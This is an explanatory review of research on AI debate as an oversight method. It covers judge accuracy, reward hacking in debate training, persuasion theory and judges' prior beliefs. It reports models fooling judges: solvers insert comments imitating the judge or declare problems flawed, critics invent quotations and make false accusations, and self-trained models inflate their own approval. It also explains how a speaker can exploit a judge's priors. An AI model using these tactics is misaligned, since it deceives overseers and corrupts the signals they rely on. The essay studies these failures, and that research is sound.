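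The researchers also tracked how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. Like macro-F1, their measure doesn't flatter a judge who approves everything. It is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 for one who is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

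TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves, and FN the right answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.58. If Alice learns to fool the judge, the judge might approve 74 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, but its MCC falls to 0.24. The MCC also falls if Bob talks the judge into rejecting right answers, so a drop in MCC can reveal hacking by either side.

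Without Bob, the MCC declined steadily. Alice learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Alice also learned to declare problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice didn't learn to insert the imitative comments.

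Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. The usual instructions were to confirm right solutions and criticise only serious errors. Early in training, Bob often conceded. But a critic who confirms a right solution gets almost no reward, and by late in training Bob rarely conceded, regardless of the instructions. Many of the critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others complained about small ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex.

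### The word limit

In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They became very long, and Bob won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in an accompanying blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins every vote, Alice receives zero reward for both right and wrong solutions, so training does not reinforce the right ones.

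The researchers solved this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. But Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and the penalty dealt with only one of the judge's weaknesses. Bob still used bold text and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players.

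Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly defend letting Bob be dishonest. The developer keeps only Alice's first answer for actual use, so Bob's honesty doesn't matter in itself. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who must make the strongest possible case even if the client is guilty. They add that Bob has the advantage of tailoring the attack to Alice's solution, while Alice has to write one that will survive any attack. This makes the training demanding for Alice, but they still worry about the hacking.

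Bob behaved worse when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems. Bob then made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, though Alice used capital letters and accusations too. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal made no difference. This is some evidence that the chance to reply is useful in training, which experiments on finished debaters couldn't test.

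In another experiment, the researchers trained Bob to persuade the judge of the truth by arguing for right solutions and against wrong ones. They used the correct answers to set the reward. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

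### When the critic hacks the judge and the solver still improves

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment that had a similar design but easier mathematics problems. Although the solver became more accurate during training, the judge became worse at recognising correct solutions because the critic learned to call every solution wrong. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first say the solution looked correct, then call it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

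A solver can learn from a judge who is getting worse, as long as right solutions get a higher average reward than wrong ones. Suppose a harsh critic cuts the judge's approval of right solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions but still approves them more often than wrong ones. The danger is that a better critic could close the remaining gap.

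Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, makes the same point about imperfect rewards, and in 2026 it tested a substitute for training that takes fewer resources. The group generated many answers and selected those the judge scored highest, a method known as best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged. For each question, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model acted as the judge, reading the arguments and estimating the probability that each solution was right. The researchers could then strengthen each role separately by choosing the solutions that scored highest and the critiques that lowered the scores most.

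On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and adding a rebuttal helped further. On visual puzzles, even selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal hurt. Selecting the strongest critiques made no significant difference on average, but the main experiment had only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small effect.

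They noticed that strong critiques often won by giving a specific input on which the program would fail. In one example, a random walk starts at the centre of a tree with two branches and has to visit both. The program's formula gives an average of 6 steps. The winning critique put the average at 4, and the judge's approval fell to zero. The correct average is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first branch and then four on average to reach the other. The critic was right that the program was wrong but gave a false reason, and selection by verdict rewards a false reason as much as a correct one.

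### Self-play without an opponent

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, examined a setup with no critic. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answers grade-school mathematics questions and judges its own answers. Training then makes it favour the kinds of answer it accepted. Zhou told the model to answer briefly, without its usual reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. Zhou then checked the answers against an answer key that neither the judge nor the training could use.

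After two rounds, the judge's approval had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approval, this inflation disappeared. The new mistakes also fooled models that had taken no part in the training. These figures come from the run with the mildest effect:

| Judge | Wrong answers approved before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
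| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, only if all approve | 44% | 55% |

The gap between approval and accuracy has a simple formula. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge approves and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to disguise. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only about 9 points. Hacking doesn't always occur, even when accuracy is low enough to allow it. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, it occurred in three of five training runs.

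Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was given cut its approval of wrong answers to about 1%. When the judge was instead told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it approved 72% of them. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching an answer that the judge had worked out alone, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, as this one did 93% of the time. On programming problems, where the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, the same method made it easier to fool. The method would therefore be weakest on questions the judge can't answer alone, which are the ones debate is supposed to help with.

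### Persuasion and new questions

A model trained on correct answers may do well on the training questions and much worse on new ones. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared rewarding correct answers with rewarding persuasion, using debates about stories that the judge couldn't see. They improved the models' instructions without changing the models themselves. They started with 35 instructions, ranging from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "Your father just died yesterday". In each of 20 rounds, they held a tournament, dropped half of the instructions, and had a model write variations on the rest.

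One version of the tournament favoured instructions that won debates, and the other favoured pairs of instructions that together led the judge to the right answer. Judge accuracy usually dropped less from training questions to new ones when the researchers selected for winning. The drop was smaller in 83% of the conditions they tried, by up to 13.9 percentage points.

Selection for winning had a smaller drop in score between training questions and new ones partly because it often scored lower than selection for correct answers on the training questions. On new questions, it frequently matched or beat selection for correct answers. Some training sets had only three questions, which makes memorisation very easy. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, though, selection for correct answers had the slightly smaller drop. In one run, instructions to deceive overtook instructions to reason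 in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only goal.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern but interpreted it less favourably. Rewards from their judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards for correct answers did. They suggest that tricks that fool the judge may generalise more easily than mathematical skills, because a judge tends to make the same kinds of mistake on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

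### Why the results disagree

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the concurrent one mainly to the difficulty of the problems. In the concurrent experiment, the solver could already answer most of the problems, and the judge was already good at checking the answers. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that objects only to wrong ones can win at most 5% of the debates, so it gains most by learning to attack right ones. If 70% are right, there are six times as many real errors to find. Harder problems may therefore reduce the critic's incentive to mislead the judge but increase the solver's, since by Zhou's formula a solver that is often wrong has more to gain from fooling the judge.

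The rules of the debate could also explain part of the difference. The concurrent experiment's critics could write several hundred words and, in the longer version, spoke last. Google DeepMind limited its critics to 150 words, and Reedi and colleagues set the same limit for each argument. No experiment has varied the difficulty and the word limit separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

In Guan and Hou's failed prover-estimator training, the prover mostly didn't learn. Its average reward stayed near or below zero, and the AI model that ruled on the final claims was a noisy source of rewards. The abstract describes models that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover would have to learn something to do that. Longer training would have been slow, since the largest version took four days to complete 120 rounds.

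The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic with good instructions did about as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. One possible reason for the conflict is that best-of-N chooses among answers to a single question, so the solver can't acquire habits that work on every question. Over a long training run, a solver has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. If so, a fixed critic could look adequate in a short test but fail when a developer trains against it for longer.

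## How a judge's prior beliefs decide which arguments succeed

The same argument can succeed with one judge and fail with another who reasons equally well, because they started with different prior beliefs. Suppose an argument presents evidence that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies every judge's odds by ten, but the change in percentage points depends on the judge's prior.

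| Prior | Posterior | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 24% | 75.9% | 51.9 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 |
| 97% | 99.7% | 2.7 |

A good argument for something the judge already believes therefore scores almost nothing, or exactly nothing if the evaluator counts only reversed verdicts. Log-odds avoid this problem, since every row except the first shows a change of 2.30. But no scale helps if the judge starts at 0%, because her odds are zero and multiplying them by ten still gives zero. Likewise, no argument against the claim can move a judge who starts at 100%. Someone who types "0%" in a survey may only be rounding down, but if the judge means it literally, no argument for the claim can change her mind.

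### The prosecutor's investigation

Between those extremes, a speaker who knows the judge's prior can tailor the argument to it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much a speaker can gain this way when the judge is fully rational.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if her posterior probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides in advance how to investigate, such as which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

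With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that is deliberately imperfect:

- A guilty defendant always looks guilty.
- An innocent defendant looks guilty with probability 3/7 and innocent with probability 4/7.

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones look guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When a defendant looks guilty, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 30/60, or 50%, which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

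The trick works because the judge convicts whenever her credence in guilt is at least 50%. Raising her credence above 50% doesn't help the prosecutor, and lowering it from 30% to zero doesn't hurt him, because the verdict stays the same. So he clears 40 defendants completely, which raises her credence in the guilt of each of the other 60 to exactly 50%.

The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate overall. If she had acquitted everyone without it, she would have been right about 70 defendants. With it, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70.

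### The general limit

The expected-posterior rule sets a ceiling on what any such speaker can achieve. Let p be the judge's prior, t the credence at which she convicts, and c the probability that she convicts. Her posterior is at least t when she convicts and at least 0 when she doesn't, and its average must equal p. So

p ≥ c × t + (1 − c) × 0, which gives c ≤ p/t

For the prosecutor, the ceiling p/t is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. (If p is at or above t, the judge convicts everyone by default.) The speaker reaches the ceiling if the judge's posterior is always exactly t when she convicts and 0 when she acquits. This requires an innocent defendant to look guilty with probability p(1 − t)/[t(1 − p)], which is 3/7 in the example.

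The prosecutor can gain less when the judge is stricter. If she considers convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, her threshold for convicting is 90%. With the prior still at 30%, the best he can do is as follows.

| Threshold | Highest conviction rate | Innocent defendants she convicts | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 43% | 70% |
| 75% | 40% | 14% | 90% |
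| 90% | 33% | 5% | 97% |

The scoring rule matters as well as the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker should reveal everything if the reward curves upward as the judge's credence rises, and nothing if it curves downward. A speaker who earns the square of the judge's movement therefore does best by revealing everything. A speaker who earns the judge's final credence in percentage points neither gains nor loses on average by revealing information, because the judge's expected posterior equals the judge's prior. The debaters hired by Michael and colleagues earned the logarithm of the judge's credence, which curves downward. A lone speaker with that reward would prefer to say nothing, since a fall in the judge's credence lowers her reward more than an equal rise increases it. A half-informative investigation like the prosecutor's is rewarded when the payoff depends on a verdict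 or threshold.

### What the prosecutor needs

The prosecutor can reach the ceiling only if the judge knows how the investigation works and can trust the reported result. He must commit to a design and be unable to falsify what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he can withhold results without changing the outcome if the judge knows the design and can verify what he reports, because she then treats silence with suspicion. They compare him to drug researchers, who must register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. An AI developer that chose which safety tests to run would have a similar kind of influence even if it published every result.

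The prosecutor's gain is an upper limit for every form of communication with a rational judge, including those in which the speaker can't commit or can lie. This makes p/t useful as a check. If a judge with priors of 30% and a threshold of 50% accepted 80% of a speaker's claims over many unrelated questions, when the limit is 60%, then either her priors were too low or she updated badly, perhaps by forgetting that the speaker had selected the evidence.

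The prosecutor must also know the prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge's threshold is 50%, the judge's credence in guilt could be anywhere from 50% to 100% for each conviction and anywhere up to 50% for each acquittal, so the share of guilty defendants could be as low as 20% or as high as 70%. A wrong guess can lose the prosecutor convictions. If he uses the 3/7 design and the true share is 20%, a guilty-looking defendant is only 37% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts nobody. If the true share is 40%, the prosecutor wins convictions in 66% of cases instead of a possible 80%.

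### What a second speaker changes

The prosecutor also needs to control all the information that reaches the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that an unexpected witness could upset his plan, and a defence lawyer has good reason to look for one.

Suppose the defence can order one more test on the 60 defendants who look guilty. The test proves that one of them is guilty and reveals nothing about the rest. The other 59 include 29 guilty people, so the judge's credence in the guilt of each drops to 49%. She acquits all 59, and the number of convictions falls from 60 to 1.

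A prosecutor who expects this needs convictions that no further evidence can overturn, so the judge has to be certain of guilt. Because of the competition between the lawyers, his best plan is now an investigation that reveals who is guilty, even though neither lawyer cares about the truth. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

All this depends on whether the defence can obtain whatever evidence the prosecutor left out. If it can't, the 60 convictions stand. Debate has the same requirement, and the honest debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues didn't always meet it.

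### Tailoring the case to the judge

Outside the courtroom example, a speaker can usually choose the claim as well as the evidence. Suppose a judge assigns a 45% probability to the claim that a monitoring method would catch most attempts at deception and 5% to the claim that it would catch all of them. A speaker who needs a favourable verdict will defend the first claim because the judge's belief in it is already close to the threshold. The speaker can then present evidence the judge lacks, leave out whatever she distrusts, and stop as soon as her belief crosses the threshold. The speaker can also change the framing, telling a cautious judge about the risks of having no monitor and an impatient one about the time it saves.

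It is less clear how much this helps in practice, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI model was barely more persuasive when it had personal information about the listener.

Models try to match the judge when they can choose sides. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models for their opinion on each question several times, varying the wording, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge whose character clashed with its opinion, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was given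 a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge. When the researchers gave no description of the judge, the models rarely abandoned their own opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected no opponent, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they expected one.

The switch probably lost the models votes, since all four were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion in debates where each model argued both sides of every question. But the judge in these debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been told to be objective and never saw the description the debaters were adapting to. The experiment therefore can't show whether tailoring works on a judge who holds the described views.

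Carro and colleagues interpret the advantage of sincere debaters as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could also explain this advantage. When the researchers repeated a question with different speakers, the judge chose the same side in about 78% of consultancies and 85% of debates. They conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. Developers train their models on similar text, so the judge may well share the debaters' opinions on questions like whether to invent a professional qualification. If so, a debater defending its own opinion would usually be defending the judge's too.

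Another comparison fits this explanation. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model, one for each side, without knowing which side the model believed. It tended to prefer the argument against the model's opinion, finding it clearer and more relevant, even though that side won fewer debates.

### When the prior colours the rating

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports three experiments suggesting that a judge's opinion of a claim is hard to keep out of her assessment, even when she is asked only how good the argument is. Participants first said what they believed about eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated an argument for each one. The good arguments summarised material from a bipartisan educational website. In the third experiment, the weaker arguments either contradicted themselves or simply appealed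 to authority.

People could tell good arguments from bad ones and rated the good ones higher. But they also preferred arguments for claims they already believed, and the largest effect of belief was bigger than the largest effect of quality. That comparison depends partly on how bad the bad arguments were, and worse ones might have reversed it. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) had found a similar pattern in online debates, where beliefs tied to readers' politics and religion mattered more than the debaters' use of language.

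It is partly reasonable for a judge's prior beliefs to affect her rating of an argument. If she has good grounds to think the conclusion is false, she should suspect an error in the argument even if she can't find one. But the evaluator wants to learn about the argument, and learns little from a rating that mostly repeats her prior.

AI judges also confuse agreement with quality. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" got a 1, and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" got a 6. Neither sentence gives a reason, and human raters gave both a 1. All 15 models tested showed this bias. The average gap between the ratings of a false or harmful claim and its negation ranged from under 1 point for the least affected model on harmful claims to 3.4 points for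 the most affected model on misinformation.

The researchers read the explanations that models gave for rating unsupported sentences highly. In 88% of them, the model wrote that the sentence offered no evidence but still justified the high rating, typically on the grounds that the sentence was true. Instructing the models to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement did not remove the bias, and it made the bias worse in more than a third of conditions.

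The bias also affected debates. Zahraei and colleagues wrote identically structured speeches for both sides of a question and asked models to score them. On claims about harmful stereotypes, Gemma-2-9b scored the speaker on the true side 2.2 points higher, while OLMo-3-7B scored that speaker only 0.4 points higher. When OLMo had to explain its reasoning, its gap grew to 2.9 points.

This gives experimenters who measure judge accuracy another reason to record the judge's verdict before the debate. When the judge's prior is wrong, the same habit will favour the wrong speaker, and without an answer key nobody can tell whether the prior is right.

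The researchers also tested a case with no truth to favour, because favouring true claims might be a sensible shortcut. They invented a person called Dr. Soriel Anvik and trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating for the bare statement "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its ratings for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. These are extreme cases, and the average changes were between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. The researchers warn that training a model on documents praising a company or an ideology may produce a judge that overrates arguments for that company or ideology. Most of the models they tested were small, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is uncertain.

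### Why the same evidence can drive people apart

Two judges can also start with the same credence in a claim, hear the same evidence, reason correctly and still move in opposite directions. This happens when they disagree about a background assumption that affects what the evidence means.

Suppose an AI model gets a perfect score on a set of honesty tests. Two judges both start with a 50% credence that the model is honest, and they agree on these invented probabilities of a perfect score:

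| | Model can't recognise tests | Model can recognise tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model is honest | 60% | 60% |
| Model is dishonest | 10% | 90% |

A speaker who shows two judges the same test results can make one more confident that a model is honest and the other less confident. Suppose both judges start with 50% credence that the model is honest, and then learn that it got a perfect score. They agree that an honest model would get a perfect score 60% of the time, because it sometimes slips up. They also agree that a dishonest model would get one 90% of the time if it recognised the test, because it would take care to avoid mistakes, and 10% of the time if it didn't. The first judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise tests, so she expects a dishonest model to get a perfect score with probability 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%. Her credence in the model's honesty rises to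 60/(60 + 18), or 77%. The second judge thinks there is a 90% chance that the model can recognise tests, which raises that probability to 82%, so her credence falls to 60/(60 + 82), or 42%.

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia argue in *Change My View* that disagreements of this kind explain much of why arguments fail. They cite work by Jern, Chang and Kemp showing that rational people with different background beliefs quite often polarise. Their real-world example is the 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony about her accusation against him. Before the hearing, 42% of people in a national poll were unsure whom to believe. Afterward, only 22% were, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

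Their own model is simpler than the honesty example. Evidence bears on a background assumption M, such as whether a witness is reliable, and M bears on the claim C. If two people agree about how M bears on C, then after they hear the evidence

difference in credence in C = [P(C given M) − P(C given not M)] × difference in credence in M

For example, if C is 80% likely when M is true and 30% likely when it is false, two people who are 70 percentage points apart on M will be 35 points apart on C. In this model, evidence can widen the gap between two people, but it moves both of them in the same direction. Evidence moves them in opposite directions only if the background assumption changes whether it counts for or against the claim, as happens with the honesty tests. In either case, a speaker may achieve more by discussing the assumption first than by presenting more evidence.

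Freeborn and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3,051 discussions on r/ChangeMyView. An AI model labelled the strategies in each reply, and the researchers estimated how each strategy related to whether the poster awarded a delta. Conceding a point (a coefficient of +0.86) and showing empathy (+0.39) were associated with more deltas. Changing the subject (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and, to a lesser extent, using logic and evidence (−0.16) were associated with fewer.

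In one discussion, a poster argued that a well-paid, unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. An unsuccessful reply began by saying the poster had failed to account for happiness. A successful reply agreed that money makes people happier up to a point, then argued that beyond a comfortable income, loving the work matters more.

The researchers take this as evidence that concessions align background assumptions, but they acknowledge they haven't yet controlled for topic or length. People may also concede more readily to posters who already seem open to persuasion. The successful reply may have worked because it defended a modest claim. The poster could accept that money matters less above a certain income without giving up much of the original view. Since a delta doesn't record how far the view changed, a speaker who wants deltas has good reason to ask for small changes.

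### Debate before judges with opposing views

An opposing speaker might help some judges more than others if they bring different assumptions to a claim. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. They selected 68 people in the United States from 650 candidates to serve as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A typical claim of this sort is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

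In each session, a judge marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then heard three rounds of argument from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and could ask questions before answering again. The debaters and consultant could cite reference sources, and the consultant argued a randomly assigned side. The researchers analysed 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

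| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after | Average shift in confidence toward the truth | Sessions with a shift toward the truth | Sessions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +15.3 | 58.6% | 24.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −12.6 | 47.1% | 38.3% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +14.6 | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +6.9 | 50.2% | 34.8% |

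Debate brought both groups to about 70% accuracy. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptical ones, though the advantage for skeptical judges is not statistically significant. The difference between the two advantages isn't significant either (p = 0.13), so the study doesn't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more. The two groups also began with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general attitude to the pandemic was apparently a poor predictor of whether they were right about a specific claim.

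The judge's first answer mattered more. When the consultant argued against it, correct consultants persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had been wrong, and incorrect consultants persuaded 50.7% of those who had been right. Correct consultants were therefore more persuasive, yet these judges' overall accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. An incorrect consultant faced a judge who was right in 140 sessions and changed the judge's answer in about 71 of them, while a correct consultant faced a judge who was wrong in only 83 and changed the answer in about 62. When judges already tend to be right, a speaker assigned a side at random has more chances to overturn a true belief than a false one.

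Rahman and colleagues also divided the judges by how confident they were at the start.

| Initial confidence | Right answers that became wrong: debate | Right answers that became wrong: consultancy | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

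Debate's advantage came mainly from protecting right answers. None of the differences in how often judges corrected wrong answers was significant, and two thirds of the judges who were confidently wrong were still wrong after a debate. An opponent can stop a judge from being talked out of a true belief, but seems much less useful for correcting a firmly held false one.

Consultancy also left judges with misplaced confidence. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points with a consultant and 9.9 with debaters. The researchers measured how accurate the judges' confidence was with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence (as a fraction) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy,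 so judges who heard a consultant would have scored better by reporting 50% every time.

In a second study, GPT-4o judged the debates using a persona based on a human participant's age, politics, COVID-19 views and other traits. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Telling the debaters the judge's beliefs thus made little difference to accuracy, but both debaters had the information, so any advantage from tailoring arguments may have cancelled out. To see whether the findings extended beyond COVID-19, the researchers also tested AI judges, but not human ones, on claims about climate change.

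The personas didn't make the AI judges better stand-ins for people in debates. GPT-4o agreed with the human judge's verdict in 66.1% of debates when it had that judge's persona and in 67.9% when it had none.

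## Choosing the judge

If a judge's prior beliefs affect which arguments succeed, an evaluator might look for a judge who has no opinion yet. In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen defined a successful argument in terms of such judges.

### Van Inwagen's neutral audience

Van Inwagen proposes that an argument for a claim succeeds if it could convince an audience of "ideal agnostics" that the claim is true while an ideal opponent argues against it. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (Hu, 2017) describes the speakers and audience as all being as intelligent as possible, intellectually honest and endlessly patient. They have a quiet room, a blackboard and unlimited time. The agnostics don't lean towards either side, but they want to know which is right.

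These conditions rule out cases where an argument succeeds for reasons unrelated to its quality. A real audience may side with a speaker because it already agreed, ran out of time before hearing the objections, or couldn't hear them. Van Inwagen considered a stricter test, in which the argument must convert the opponent, but he doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical claim could convert a determined opponent, however rational.

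The definition also avoids making an argument's success depend on who hears it. Hu finds it odd to say that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem succeeds for mathematicians and fails for politicians who can't follow it. Success still depends partly on time and culture, because van Inwagen's agnostics share the common beliefs of our own. An argument that space is infinite might have convinced eighteenth-century agnostics but not today's. A successful argument can therefore have a false conclusion.

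Van Inwagen thinks no well-known argument for a substantive philosophical claim passes the test. Philosophers have long debated these arguments in conditions he considers close enough to ideal. If one of the arguments could convert neutral judges, many more philosophers would probably accept its conclusion by now.

In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) calls an argument "knockdown" if rejecting it would be strongly irrational for anyone who understands it and has no reason to doubt that they do. Ballantyne doubts that expert disagreement shows an argument isn't knockdown, because experts might reject it out of shared bias or because they misunderstood it, which is easy to do in philosophy. In that case, Ballantyne writes, "complaints should be lodged with the audience, not the argument". Agreement also proves little about whether the conclusion is true, since nineteenth-century physicists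 plausibly had a knockdown argument that light travels through the ether, a substance that doesn't exist.

Ballantyne adds that if other fields have knockdown arguments, philosophy probably does too. Historians have established that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. *On Knockdown Arguments* (2015) replies that such an argument may beg the question when philosophers use it, because someone who seriously doubts that the past is real won't accept the date of birth.

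Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object that the ideal audience is incoherent. An obviously valid argument from a few premises that everybody knows ought to count as a success, but perfect reasoners would already have drawn its conclusion, so none of them could be agnostic about it. Hu answers that a person can know two facts without putting them together. For example, you may know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants, and that people send flowers to graves, without having concluded that people send reproductive structures to graves. McGrath and Kelly could reply that agnostics with unlimited time would work through every combination of facts they know, so Hu gives them unlimited time only once the debate starts. This keeps the definition coherent, but it means that the ideal judge can't have thought about the question too thoroughly beforehand.

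Other philosophers have proposed easier tests. Hanna (2015), in *Philosophical success*, offers one that some philosophical arguments can pass. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* keeps the neutral audience but doesn't require it to adopt the view in full. Scoring belief change is one way to apply that idea, since an argument gets credit for moving an agnostic from 50% to 65%.

### What neutrality costs

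The people who know most about AI alignment have usually formed opinions about it. An evaluator who excludes anyone with an opinion must choose between people who haven't studied the question and people who have studied it but remain undecided. The undecided people have already heard the arguments that persuaded their colleagues and were not persuaded. They may be unusually careful, or they may demand more evidence than anyone can provide on this question.

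Alexander makes a similar point against van Inwagen. If an able opponent can always raise a reasonable doubt, the ideal agnostics will stay agnostic forever, and any ideal thinker who holds a view must hold it for a non-philosophical reason.

A judge who is neutral about a claim may also not be neutral about the assumptions behind it. Two judges who start at 50% can move in opposite directions if they disagree about what the evidence means. An evaluator could instead recruit judges with opposing views, as Rahman and colleagues did for COVID-19, and check whether an argument moves them all in the same direction.

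### Laypeople, experts and AI models

Laypeople are easier to recruit than experts and often have no firm opinion on technical questions. But if a layperson rejects a technical argument, the evaluator can't tell whether the argument was bad or the judge couldn't follow it. A debate can break an argument into smaller steps, though the judge still has to be able to assess each one.

Experts can follow more of an argument, but there are fewer of them, and their careers or reputations may depend on the answer. Ballantyne also mentions the worry that philosophers may be experts on what other philosophers wrote, or on how to construct a valid argument, but not on which theories are true. Similarly, an alignment researcher may have trained many models but have no track record of predicting the behavior of much more capable ones.

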